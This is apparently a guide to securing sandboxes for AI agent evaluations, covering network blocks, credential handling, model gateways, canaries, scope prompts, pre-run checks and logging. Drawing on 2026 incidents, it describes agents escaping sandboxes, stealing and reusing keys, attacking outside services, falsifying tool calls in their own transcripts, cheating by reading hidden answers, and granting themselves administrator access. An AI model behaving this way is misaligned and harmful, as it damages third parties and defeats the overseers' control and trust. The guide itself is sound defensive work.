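| A team member's laptop | Rented machine, through an encrypted login | Start or stop the batch; copy the results | Permitted, from the team's own addresses only |
| Any other computer | Rented machine | None | Blocked |
| Rented machine | Package registries, GitHub and image registries | Install updates and build the images | Permitted before the batch; blocked before the first run starts |
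| Rented machine | The cloud provider's name server | Find the model API's address | Permitted |
| Harness | Model API | Send model calls | Permitted |
| Model developer's servers | The web, through built-in search | None; the tasks don't need it | Switched off in the harness |
| Harness | Containers, through Docker | Run the agent's commands and the hidden tests | Permitted; uses no network connection |
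| Agent's container | Database container of the same run | Complete the five database tasks | Permitted, on that run's private network |
| Containers | Other runs, the rented machine and other internal services | None | Blocked |
| Containers | Outside name servers and the cloud metadata address | None | Blocked |
| Containers | The internet, over IPv4 or IPv6, including PyPI and GitHub | None; the images already contain the software | Blocked |

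## How should keys, accounts and identifying details be kept out of the agent's reach?

If one of these blocks fails, the damage depends partly on which credentials the agent can find. OpenAI's agents moved from one system to the next partly by using keys they collected along the way, some of which belonged to people who had nothing to do with the test.

An agent can also leak a secret during harmless work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support. Nobody tried to trick the agents, but the study concluded that leaks in ordinary use are a serious safety problem in their own right. Telling an agent to keep a key private is therefore weak protection, and it is safer to keep the key where the agent can't read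 it.

### What a harness holds, and how it leaks

| Secret | What an agent could do with it | How it typically gets into a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Run up a bill; use the model in the team's name | Environment variables; a settings file in the image |
| Cloud credentials | Start machines, read storage, change firewall rules | The metadata address; a mounted home folder |
| Registry and repository tokens | Read private code; publish packages or code changes | Build settings; version history |
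| Researchers' own logins | Anything the researcher can do | A mounted home folder; a shared login session |
| The scorer's answers | Get full marks without solving the task | Files copied in too early; version history |

Environment variables are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Harnesses usually read the model key from one, often loaded from a file called `.env`. If a task's Compose file loads the same `.env` file, Docker passes the key to the container, and any command run there can print it. According to OpenAI, the first secrets that Hugging Face's servers exposed in July were also in environment variables.

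A researcher's home folder often contains cloud keys, login keys and saved repository passwords, so mounting it in a container exposes them all. The group's launch script already rejects any task that mounts a host folder.

Docker images can also contain secrets. A common build instruction, `COPY . .`, copies the whole project folder into the image, including any `.env` file and the project's version history. Deleting a key in a later build step hides it from the agent, but anyone who obtains the image can recover the key from the earlier layer, which Docker keeps. Listing such files in a `.dockerignore` file keeps them out of the image. If a build step needs a token, Docker's build secrets feature supplies it for that step without storing it in the image.

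Error messages can expose keys, which is easy to miss. A custom tool's code runs in the harness, where the keys are. If a web request fails and the tool returns the full error, the text may include the key, and the harness will pass it to the model. Custom tools should return their own short error message instead.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

Deleting a key or an answer from a repository leaves it in the version history. According to OpenAI, most of the cheating it observed in its models involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. The repositories in the four-person group's tasks may include later versions with the bug already fixed. The group can remove the history from a copy of each repository before building the image:

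```bash
git checkout <version-before-the-fix>
rm -rf .git
git init && git add -A && git commit -m "Start"
```

Inspect copies the files listed for a task into the sandbox at the start of the run, so the hidden tests should not be on that list. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use simulated business services, the container likewise starts with everything the agent needs for the task, but no reference answers or grading tools.

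*ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, goes further. It keeps the answers in a separate scoring environment that the agent can't access and that has no network connection. Before scoring begins, it stops the agent and any programs the agent left running, because those programs could keep improving the submission after time is up. It then runs the submitted tool under an account that can't read the answers, and calculates the score in a separate process. Finally, it compares digital fingerprints of the submitted files taken before and after scoring to detect changes.

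The group can copy the main idea by giving each task a second container with no network access. When the agent finishes, the harness copies the repaired repository and the hidden tests into this container and runs the tests there. Some risk remains because the tests still have to run the agent's code, which could interfere with the result.

A separate environment also fails if the agent can write to it. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. The agent found a way to put files in the environment that held the library, then copied the original into its submission.

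*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that agents could work out ExploitGym's flags from the benchmark's published code without breaching isolation. For tasks with a flag, the harness should create a new random one for each run. There is no equivalent protection for public bug fixes, which a model may have learned in training.

### The model gateway

The group's agent never needs the model key, but an agent that runs inside the sandbox, such as a command-line coding assistant, has to call the model itself. A model gateway lets it do so without the real key. The gateway is a service outside the sandbox that holds the key and forwards only model calls:

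1. Before a run, the harness asks the gateway for a temporary key. The gateway ties this key to one run, one model, a spending cap and an expiry time.
2. The harness gives the sandbox the temporary key and the gateway's address. The network rules block every other outside destination.
3. The agent's program sends its model calls to the gateway instead of the developer's API.
4. The gateway checks that the temporary key is valid, that the run is under its cap and that the request is an ordinary call to the permitted model. It rejects anything else, including built-in web search.
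5. The gateway replaces the temporary key with the real one and forwards the call to the developer.
6. It returns the model's reply and adds the cost to the run's total.
7. When the run ends, the harness cancels the temporary key.

The agent can still waste its allowance, but it can't spend more than the cap or use the key after the run. Anthropic requires its cyber evaluation partners to keep API keys outside the test environment and to verify this before every evaluation.

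The gateway described in METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* sends each developer's key only to addresses approved for that key, so a changed setting can't redirect the key to someone else's server. It gives the same response whether a model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it, so nobody can discover the names of confidential models by guessing. It replaces some of the cloud provider's error messages because the originals identify the account. When it rejects a request for built-in web search, the error message leaves out the setting that would allow the search, because METR assumes that the model under test may be reading the message.

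On METR's platform, even the harness has no developer key, only a short-lived login to the gateway. All the tasks in a batch share that login, which is reasonable because no sandbox receives it. When agents call the gateway themselves, each run needs its own temporary key so the team can track that run's spending and cut it off without stopping the others.

The gateway is itself a risk because, like OpenAI's package mirror, it connects to both the sandbox and the internet, and it also holds a valuable key. It should run on its own machine, have no other function and receive regular updates.

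A small team can use an existing gateway instead of writing one. According to AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect can call models through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that can issue keys with their own budgets and expiry dates. Inspect also has an agent bridge, which relays model calls from a program in the sandbox to the harness. The sandbox then needs neither a key nor a network connection, so teams that already use Inspect should try the bridge first.

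For the weekend batch, the four-person group can do without a gateway. It should create an API key for this batch alone, in a separate project if the developer offers them, and limit the key's spending. If a few trial runs cost about 80 cents each, the 500 runs should cost about $400. A cap of $500 leaves some margin and limits the loss if an agent breaks through gVisor and takes the key. Some developers' spending limits only trigger a warning email. Prepaid credit with automatic top-up switched off is usually a firmer limit, provided nobody else draws on the same balance. Inspect can also limit each run's tokens, so one stuck agent can't spend the whole budget.

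### Credentials that the task needs

Some tasks require a credential for something other than the model, such as a private dataset, but the agent may not need to hold it. METR uses a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests, for example to copy one private repository. The proxy's rules should name the exact pages that may receive the credential, because a page that repeats the request back to the sender would reveal it to the agent. NVIDIA also recommends adding secrets from outside the sandbox instead of sharing them with the agent.

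If the agent must hold the credential, the team should create one for each run, unlike the credential that OpenAI's workloads shared.

A credential should allow only what the task requires. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for one server. According to OpenAI, the credentials let it read information about that server and its workload, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents found credentials with much broader permissions and got much further. This comparison is informal, but it suggests that narrow permissions can slow even a capable attacker.

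Giving credentials a short lifetime protects against copies that nobody knows about. If the 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found had expired within a day of their intended use, they would probably have been useless by the time of the attack. Credentials for an evaluation should expire soon after the run's time limit.

Any key the agent uses should belong to a disposable account that is not linked to any researcher's own account. If the agent posts something through that account, or the service closes it, the team's real projects are unaffected. The service's rules still apply, and some services don't allow extra accounts or automated use.

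Finally, someone on the team must be able to cancel the credential immediately, and should try this once before the batch starts. Stopping the sandbox isn't enough if the agent has already copied the credential elsewhere. The blogger msale00 therefore argues that an emergency stop should end the run's process and revoke its credentials and network access.

Large platforms automate much of this. METR's *Security* describes a service that exchanges a user's login for cloud credentials that work for only one job. An optional second check confirms which job is requesting the credentials. Without this check, a job started by someone with broad permissions might obtain credentials for another job's results. The check is off by default, so an organization that installs the platform has to switch it on.

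The group's five database tasks need much less. The agent needs a password to connect to the database, but the database exists for only one run, on a private network, and contains only test data, so a made-up password that the group uses nowhere else is enough.

### Why evaluations need a separate cloud account

The group opened a new cloud account for the batch, and the cloud provider enforces the boundary between that account and the old one. Credentials for the new account don't work in the old one unless someone has linked the two.

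Without such a boundary, the agents in OpenAI's July incident obtained the keys to the company's store of secrets, as well as credentials for the service that manages its cloud permissions and the system that builds its software. They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet.

Even specialists struggle to keep a busy account free of mistakes. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes having leading models search its own research platform for them. An agent under test could do the same search, but it would find little in a new account with one machine and no permissions.

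Links to the old account and other systems can undo the separation. The group should not connect the two accounts' private networks or let either account use the other's roles (sets of permissions). Nobody should log in to the old account, GitHub or email from the rented machine, since saved logins would stay there. SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine, has a feature called agent forwarding (unrelated to AI agents) that lets the remote machine use the keys on a researcher's laptop while the connection is open. The group should leave this feature off. To collect the results, a team member should download them to the laptop, so the rented machine needs no credentials for any other system.

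### What an agent can learn from names

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes in more detail the experiment in which an agent with access only to a model proxy reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

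The agent identified AISI and inferred the full name of the employee running the experiment. It pieced this together from ordinary settings:

| What the agent learned | Where it found the information | What a small team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's name | Domain names in network settings and in the certificates that servers use to prove their identity | Use neutral domain names for anything the sandbox can contact |
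| The operator's full name | A username in the container's name-lookup settings | Name machines and accounts after numbers, not people |
| The cloud provider and hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers | Accept this, since it is hard to hide |
| How AISI routed and authenticated model calls | The agent's own configuration files | Provide only a temporary key and a neutral gateway address |
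| A timeline of AISI's research | A list of more than a thousand customized models | Block requests for lists of models |

NeuralTrust, a security company that wrote about the experiment, reports that the agent also found and decoded the keys for AISI's internal model proxy. The keys were short-lived and had narrow permissions, but they helped the agent work out how the proxy was built.

AISI tried to strengthen the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to get the same information. In one round, AISI added another proxy so that the agent would see only dummy keys and disguised addresses. The agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to other services, and read AISI's name in their certificates. A proxy can hide what is behind it only if the network rules block every other route.

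The experiment shows how much an agent can learn when it tries, even if the sandbox contains no obvious secrets. AISI had told this agent to investigate, so we can't infer how often an agent would do so during ordinary work. An agent that can contact outside services may include the details it finds in its requests. It may also realize it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately performing badly. Removing every detail doesn't solve that problem because, as AISI notes, an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

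A small team should use neutral names because they take no extra work at setup, though keeping keys out of the sandbox matters much more. The team should call its rented machine something like `worker-1` and check that no image contains a member's username or email address. The command above that starts a new version history also records the name and email address of whoever runs it, so the team should set neutral ones first.

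### Fake credentials that raise an alert

A canary credential is a fake key or password that gives access to nothing and alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. No normal program has a reason to use it, so false alarms are rare. Free services such as Canarytokens can create one in a few minutes and send the alert by email. Since July, OpenAI has been adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems.

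A fake cloud key that raises an alert when used is better placed on the rented machine, outside the group's sealed containers, where an agent should find it only after breaking through gVisor. Inside the containers, the agent couldn't set off the alert, because it would have no connection through which to try the key. In a hacking test, it might also reasonably take the key for part of the exercise, so an attempt to use it would be hard to interpret.

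The cloud firewall would still stop the agent from using a fake key there, so the group needs a canary that works even when the connection is blocked. It can create a file containing a fake password for a "backup server" whose name is used for nothing else. Anyone who tries to log in must first look up the server's address, and the lookup alone triggers the alert. The rented machine can still make such lookups because it needs them to find the model API. The name must belong to the group or the alert service, because an invented one might belong to a stranger.

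A second canary can reveal whether the agent has seen the answers. The group puts a random string in a comment at the top of each hidden test file and searches the transcripts for it after the batch. If the string appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, the agent has read the tests.

*CredLeakBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how agents leak credentials, uses a stricter version of this check. It creates new fake secrets and checks a log of network traffic for leaks, never relying on the agent's account of what it did. A team should create and check its own canaries the same way.

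The absence of a canary alert is only weak evidence that the main barrier held, because an agent may notice the fake credential and leave it alone, or read the answers without printing them. Canaries are still worth setting up, because each takes only minutes and an alert means the barrier has probably failed.

### The group's credentials

Before the batch, the group writes down every credential and secret involved:

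| Item | Where it is | What it allows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | In the harness's settings on the rented machine | Calls to the model, up to $500 | The group cancels it on Monday |
| Administrator login for the new cloud account | In a password manager, with a second login step | Full control of that account | The group closes the account, or keeps it for later evaluations |
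| Login key for the rented machine | On the team's laptops | Access to that machine only | The group deletes the machine |
| The rented machine's own cloud permissions | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Registry and repository tokens | None, since the group builds its images from public sources | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Team members' GitHub, email and old cloud logins | On their laptops, never on the rented machine | Their normal work | Not affected by the batch |
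| Database password in five tasks | In that run's containers | Access to that run's test database | Inspect removes the containers |
| Hidden tests | On the rented machine, outside the agent's containers | Full marks without solving the task | The group deletes the machine |
| Fake backup password | On the rented machine, outside the containers | Nothing; trying it sends an alert to all four people | The group deletes the machine |

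## What should be checked in the task and the sandbox before a run?

The four-person group has closed its network and moved its keys out of the agent's reach, but it has not yet closely checked its 100 tasks. A faulty task is a security problem as well as a measurement problem, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish may use the rest of its budget to test the sandbox's restrictions.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

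The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models never solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

Wijk and colleagues call an ExploitGym task impossible if nobody could break in through the specific flaw given in the task, and they note that this can be hard to determine. The benchmark's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks.

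Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had given them different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow.

These figures are correlations. An agent that solves its task stops, so agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board, whatever their motives. The 198 tasks probably also include some that are merely very hard. The evidence from AISI is mixed too, since agents went out of scope with both correct and faulty prompts.

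Anthropic's simulations also had mixed results. In one, loosely based on the Hugging Face attack, the agent had no honest way to get the flag, but none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. In another, the agent could complete its ordinary programming and data tasks only by probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Most of the models tried to cross it at least some of the time. This second simulation is closer to the group's benchmark because nobody had asked the agents to hack anything.

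An impossible task therefore does not always cause trouble, and trouble can occur without one. The group should still remove any impossible tasks it finds, because an agent can pass them only by cheating, so they add nothing to an honest score.

Faulty tasks are common even at large developers. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even one careless line in a task can lead to unsafe behavior. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access and changed the time that way.

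The group's own precautions can also break tasks. For example, a test that downloads a sample file will fail if its container has no network access. The group therefore has to check its tasks after applying all its settings.

### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement sets out which targets the agent may work on, which actions it may take, where its network ends and what it should do when it is stuck. AISI's prompt had no rules for the rest of the internet, and according to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report lists this omission among five factors that may have contributed to the incident. A list of forbidden systems will always have gaps, so the statement should also forbid everything it doesn't mention.

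Anthropic advises evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A claim doesn't prohibit the agent from doing anything, and a false one can mislead it, as happened in Irregular's environment. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

For the group's tasks, the statement could read:

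```text
Fix the bug described below in the project at /repo.

You may:
- read and change files in /repo and /tmp
- run the project's programs and tests
- connect to the host "database", if this task has one, with the
  password provided

You must not:
- access the internet, or any host or service not named above
- look for the published fix or the hidden tests
- use any key, password or account not provided for this task
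- try to gain more permissions, leave the sandbox, or change how the
  run is recorded or scored

Anything not listed as permitted is out of scope. Treat every system and person you encounter as real. If you can reach something out of scope, that is a mistake in the set-up and not part of the task. Leave it alone and report it with the stop_task tool.

If a file, tool or service is missing or broken, call stop_task and
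say what is wrong. A person will check. A run that stops because of a
real fault does not count as a failure.
```

The group has to write the `stop_task` tool, which ends the run and records the reason. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this is worth the effort. Anthropic replayed the run in which its research model lost its target, but added an instruction that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the model discovered the loss, it always ended the task within four turns. In replays from a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The prompt should therefore include the offer from the start.

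Some agents may use the tool to abandon tasks that are hard but sound. The group should read every reason an agent gives for stopping, count a sound task as unsolved if the agent stopped, and publish the number of stops. It should also publish the scope statement, because extra instructions can change a benchmark score.

### What a prompt can and cannot do

Wording can make a large difference, and for Claude Opus 4.7, a statement about permission did much more to prevent contact with a real website than evidence that the site was real. Anthropic replayed the run in which the model attacked a real company's website. With nothing changed, the model went on to interact with the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business reduced this only to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in most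 of those cases the model only read pages or data. After a forceful note from the operator that access was prohibited, the model left the site alone every time.

A reminder of the scope can lose its effect quickly. Anthropic replayed Claude Mythos 5's run with a reminder inserted close to points where the model had taken harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one more turn came in between, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

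A scope statement at the top of a long run may be hundreds of turns old by the time it matters. But these replays began when the model was already far off course, and a statement at the start might keep it from going that far. Anthropic thought in July that a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. The group can also have the harness repeat the scope about every ten turns. Anthropic did not report testing regular reminders, but they take little effort to add.

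Anthropic also built simulations in which the model under test starts from the beginning. In the CTF version, which draws on its own incidents and AISI's, the only solution lay outside the stated scope. A second model played the surroundings and tried to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. The last column here comes from the simulation with ordinary programming and data tasks:

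| Model | CTF runs with a severely harmful action | Programming and data runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the second model was looking for conditions that would lead to bad behavior. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. But the CTF results leave little doubt that a model can read a scope statement and still ignore it. Good conduct in one setting also doesn't guarantee good conduct in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, but it did something severely harmful in a third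 of its CTF runs.

In all the harmful CTF runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model had come to treat something as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the infrastructure as real and the people as bots or actors. The group's statement therefore includes an instruction to treat both systems and people as real, although nobody has published a test of that instruction.

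In preliminary experiments, OpenAI saw a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure when it used its production harness and system prompt instead of the short, generic prompts it uses for research models. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. The drop is still the most encouraging result, but the harness and the prompt changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the prompt's wording contributed.

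A good prompt lowers the rate of out-of-scope actions, but only a technical barrier can block the ones that remain. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk in a large batch. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

### Names and addresses that belong to nobody else

If a barrier fails, an invented name can lead an agent to a stranger's site, even one whose name is not identical, so a search for exact matches is not enough. Irregular reports that its name check missed a real domain, which was then attacked. It also reports that one model went on to a different site, whose name was only somewhat similar, and found credentials there that someone had posted publicly.

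A team can avoid the problem for domain names by using ones that nobody can register. The internet's standards body has reserved the endings `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid`, along with `example.com`, `example.org` and `example.net`. The ending `.internal` is set aside for private networks and looks more natural in a simulated company. A team that needs an ordinary-looking public domain should buy one and keep it registered as long as anyone uses the benchmark, because a stranger can take over the name if the registration lapses.

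The numeric address ranges 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255, 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255 and 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 are for private networks, and the public internet doesn't carry traffic to them. They can still lead to the team's own office or cloud machines, so a test network should use a range that none of the team's other networks use. Invented documents that need public-looking addresses can use 192.0.2.x, 198.51.100.x and 203.0.113.x, which are set aside for examples.

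There is no reserved list of company, product or package names, so before each batch someone should look for each name and its close variants in a search engine, a domain registry, GitHub and the package registries. A task should never tell a simulated employee to install a package that doesn't exist, because anyone, including the agent, could publish one under that name.

The group invented no companies, but its tasks come from real projects that may contact real services. One command lists the web addresses in the task files:

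```bash
grep -rhoE "https?://[A-Za-z0-9.-]+" tasks/ | sort -u
```

Most of the results will be harmless links in comments. The group needs to look for files that a test downloads, which should be included in the image, and live services that a test calls, which need a local substitute. If the group misses one, an agent could be given a task it can't complete, along with the name of a server that belongs to someone else.

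### Five checks before the first run

The open connection in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic now asks partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. No controlled study has measured how many incidents these checks prevent, but they take little time.

The group can do the first four checks without a model by replacing the agent in Inspect with a stand-in, a short piece of code that runs fixed commands in the sandbox. The stand-in gets the same containers and settings as a real agent, whereas a container that someone starts by hand may have different settings.

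**1. Try the forbidden connections.** The stand-in runs this script in the containers of all 100 tasks:

```python
import socket

targets = [
    ("1.1.1.1", 443),               # the internet, by numeric address
    ("2606:4700:4700::1111", 443),  # the same, over IPv6
    ("github.com", 443),
    ("pypi.org", 443),
    ("169.254.169.254", 80),        # cloud metadata
    ("10.0.0.5", 22),               # replace with the rented machine's address
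]
for host, port in targets:
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=5).close()
        print("OPEN", host)
    except OSError:
        print("blocked", host)

try:
    socket.gethostbyname("github.com")
    print("OPEN name lookup")
except OSError:
    print("blocked name lookup")
```

A broken test can look like a closed network. If a container has no Python, for example, the script prints no "OPEN" lines because it never ran. The cloud firewall can also hide a container whose own network is open. The group therefore runs the script in three situations:

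| Where the script runs | Cloud firewall | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machine | Still open for installing software | The internet addresses are open, which proves that the script works (IPv6 may be blocked if the machine doesn't have it) |
| Every task's containers | Still open | Everything is blocked, including name lookups |
| Rented machine | Closed for the batch | The internet addresses are blocked; name lookups still work, because the harness needs them |

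For the five database tasks, the group also starts two runs at once and checks that neither can reach the other's database.

**2. Confirm the permitted connections.** The harness should get a reply from the model API with the firewall closed. In the five database tasks, the stand-in should log in to its own database. The stand-in should also call `stop_task` to confirm that the command works, since one of Anthropic's models tried to leave a run and couldn't because the quit command was broken.

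**3. Search for secrets.** The group makes a list of things the agent must not find, with one item per line and no empty lines. It includes the API key, the members' names and email addresses, and the random strings in the hidden tests. The list stays on the rented machine, and the group searches each container from outside:

```bash
docker inspect --format '{{.Config.Env}}' "$CONTAINER" | grep -F -f secrets.txt
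docker export "$CONTAINER" | grep -a -c -F -f secrets.txt
```

The first command searches the environment variables and should print nothing. The second searches the files and should print 0, although it can miss text inside compressed files. The Inspect framework copies some files into the containers when a run starts, so the group has to search containers from a stand-in run as well as the images. Inspect's option `--no-sandbox-cleanup` keeps those containers after the run ends.

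**4. Solve each task by the intended route.** The stand-in applies the published fix, and the scorer should record a pass. A second stand-in changes nothing and should fail. The group repeats both checks three times, because some tests pass or fail at random. If the published fix fails, the group repairs the task, or drops it and reports the omission. It shouldn't dismiss a failure as a glitch before finding the cause. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes approved faulty training environments because they treated automated warnings as false alarms.

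A stand-in doesn't read the prompt, so this check would have missed the error in AISI's prompts. One of the four should read each finished prompt and ask whether someone with only that information could solve the task within the scope. A task with no known solution, such as some research problems, may be impossible, so the team should give it a modest budget and make sure the agent can stop.

**5. The group runs a small pilot and reads the transcripts.** It runs the real agent once on each of ten tasks, during working hours, with someone watching. The ten tasks include two database tasks and any task that needed repair. Each run gets its full budget because trouble in Irregular's tests usually came after hundreds of turns.

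Then the group reads all ten transcripts in full, including the successes. NIST, the US standards agency, found an example in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted the result. The score alone would have shown only a correct flag. NIST identified three such cases with GPT-5 and one with OpenAI's o3.

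In the group's transcripts, the warning signs are attempts to connect to outside hosts, long searches for a missing file, interest in the scorer, and work outside `/repo`. Any of these may mean that the earlier checks missed a fault in the task.

A pilot usually catches faults that affect every run but can easily miss rare behavior. If one run in 100 goes out of scope, a ten-run pilot has only about a 10% chance of including such a run. At the rate AISI saw, 10 in 122, the chance would be about 57%.

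If any check fails, the group fixes the cause and repeats the sequence from the first check, because repairing a task can reopen a connection. It also repeats the sequence after any later change to the images, the Compose files or the firewall.

### Letting the model test its own sandbox

The script tries only the routes that the group thought of. Anthropic asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the model look for other routes. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration without running anything. Then the evaluators tell it to try to escape.

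Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations shows why these checks are worthwhile. The company found various misconfigurations that models had used and that its own staff had presumably overlooked, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources.

The escape test is also the riskiest check, because it asks an agent to do what the sandbox is meant to prevent. Anthropic says the test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and under close human supervision. The model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic also recommends testing at length, since an evaluation may give agents hundreds or thousands of chances to find a weakness.

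The first half is easy for a small team. Someone removes any keys from the Compose files, the firewall rules and the launch script, gives them to the model in an ordinary chat with no tools, and asks it to find mistakes. The answers may include false alarms, but these are quick to check.

For the second half, the group would need a disposable copy of its rented machine, with the same settings and a closed firewall. Dummy files replace the hidden tests, and the copy's API key has a spending limit of a few dollars. The copy and its firewall serve as the outer sandbox. Two people watch the test, one of whom can shut the machine down from the cloud account, and they agree on a finishing time beforehand. The group should also check that the model developer's terms allow such a test.

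A commercial model may refuse to attempt the escape, or its filters may block the attempt, and neither result is evidence of how strong the sandbox is. A failed escape is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because a few supervised hours are short compared with 500 runs. If the group can't spare two people for an afternoon, it should do the configuration review and skip the escape attempt, since an unsupervised attempt would be worse than none. Whatever the result, the group deletes the copy afterwards, because an agent that got partway out may have left changes behind.

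## What should be recorded, and what should be watched while a run is in progress?

The group checks its set-up on Friday afternoon, but over the weekend an agent may find a fault that the checks missed. On Monday, the group can work out what happened only from the records it kept.

### Four records

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The prompts, the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs | What a program did in the background after the command that started it had finished |
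| Network connections | The source, destination, time and amount of data for each connection, including blocked ones | Why the agent wanted the connection and, with encrypted traffic, what it sent |
| Host and cloud-account events | New programs, containers and logins on the machine; changes to machines, permissions and firewall rules in the account | Misuse of a permitted tool, which looks like ordinary work |
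| Configuration | The exact prompt, model version, images, harness version, limits and network rules | Anything the agent did |

Suppose the rented machine tries to contact PyPI at 2:14 on Sunday morning and the cloud firewall blocks it. From the network record alone, the group can't tell whether the attempt came from an agent or from the machine's own software updater. The host record shows that the program responsible started a minute earlier, outside every container, under a name that no updater uses. The transcripts of the ten runs in progress show which agent had been testing its sandbox. The configuration shows that this task's Compose file lacked the line for gVisor. If any of these records were missing, the group would have to guess at part of what happened.

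The transcript is the most informative of the four, but it isn't always complete or accurate. Commercial APIs often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and AISI's technical report labels the reasoning as summarized even in its illustration of the worst run. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, network and host records are a useful check because they don't depend on what a tool reports back to the harness.

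The configuration record should include what the group measured as well as what it intended. Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access, and a record of only the intended settings would have repeated the mistake. The group therefore saves the output of its connection tests with the Compose files, the firewall rules and the fingerprint of each image. Inspect's log already contains the model's name, the limits and the software versions.

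### Keeping the records out of reach

Inspect writes the transcripts on the rented machine, outside the containers. That is good enough until an agent breaks through gVisor and can rewrite them, so the group needs a second copy on a computer that the rented machine can't log in to.

A spare laptop at one member's home is enough to store copies of the records. Once a minute, it logs in to the rented machine, copies any new entries and keeps the older copies unchanged. The laptop should fetch the records, because a rented machine that sent them would need a credential for the laptop. The cloud provider keeps its own log of changes to the account, and an agent on the rented machine can't alter that log because the machine has no permissions in the account. The group usually has to turn on network connection logging itself and pay a little for it.

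The records are much harder to combine if the machines' clocks disagree. Wijk and colleagues had to work with reconstructed timestamps that may contain small errors, and many of their transcripts were missing a small part of the activity. The group running the evaluation sets every log to UTC and checks that the rented machine can still reach a time server once the firewall is closed. The large cloud providers offer a time server that works without internet access.

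Each record also needs a run identifier, because when ten runs are in progress, you can't tell from the time alone which agent was responsible. The harness can run `hostname` in each sandbox before the agent starts and save the output in the transcript. In a Docker container, this output is normally the container's ID, which also appears in Docker's event log, so you can use it to match each transcript to its log entries.

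The group should keep everything for at least a year. When Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026, the earliest incident it found was from April, and in August it found another from January. Some cloud providers delete account logs after about 90 days unless the customer exports them. Keeping records this long is a privacy risk if an agent has collected a stranger's personal data, so the group should encrypt its copy, restrict access to the four members and write down a deletion date.

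### How the incidents came to light

| Date in 2026 | Organization | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Two weeks after the first message |
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert about a program probing many network ports | One day after agents gained administrator access to the package mirror |
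| 5 July | OpenAI | An alert after the mirror stopped working | Nine days after agents gained that access |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related calls, linked to the mirror's roles | Eleven days after agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic | A search of 141,006 past runs | About three months after the earliest incident it found |
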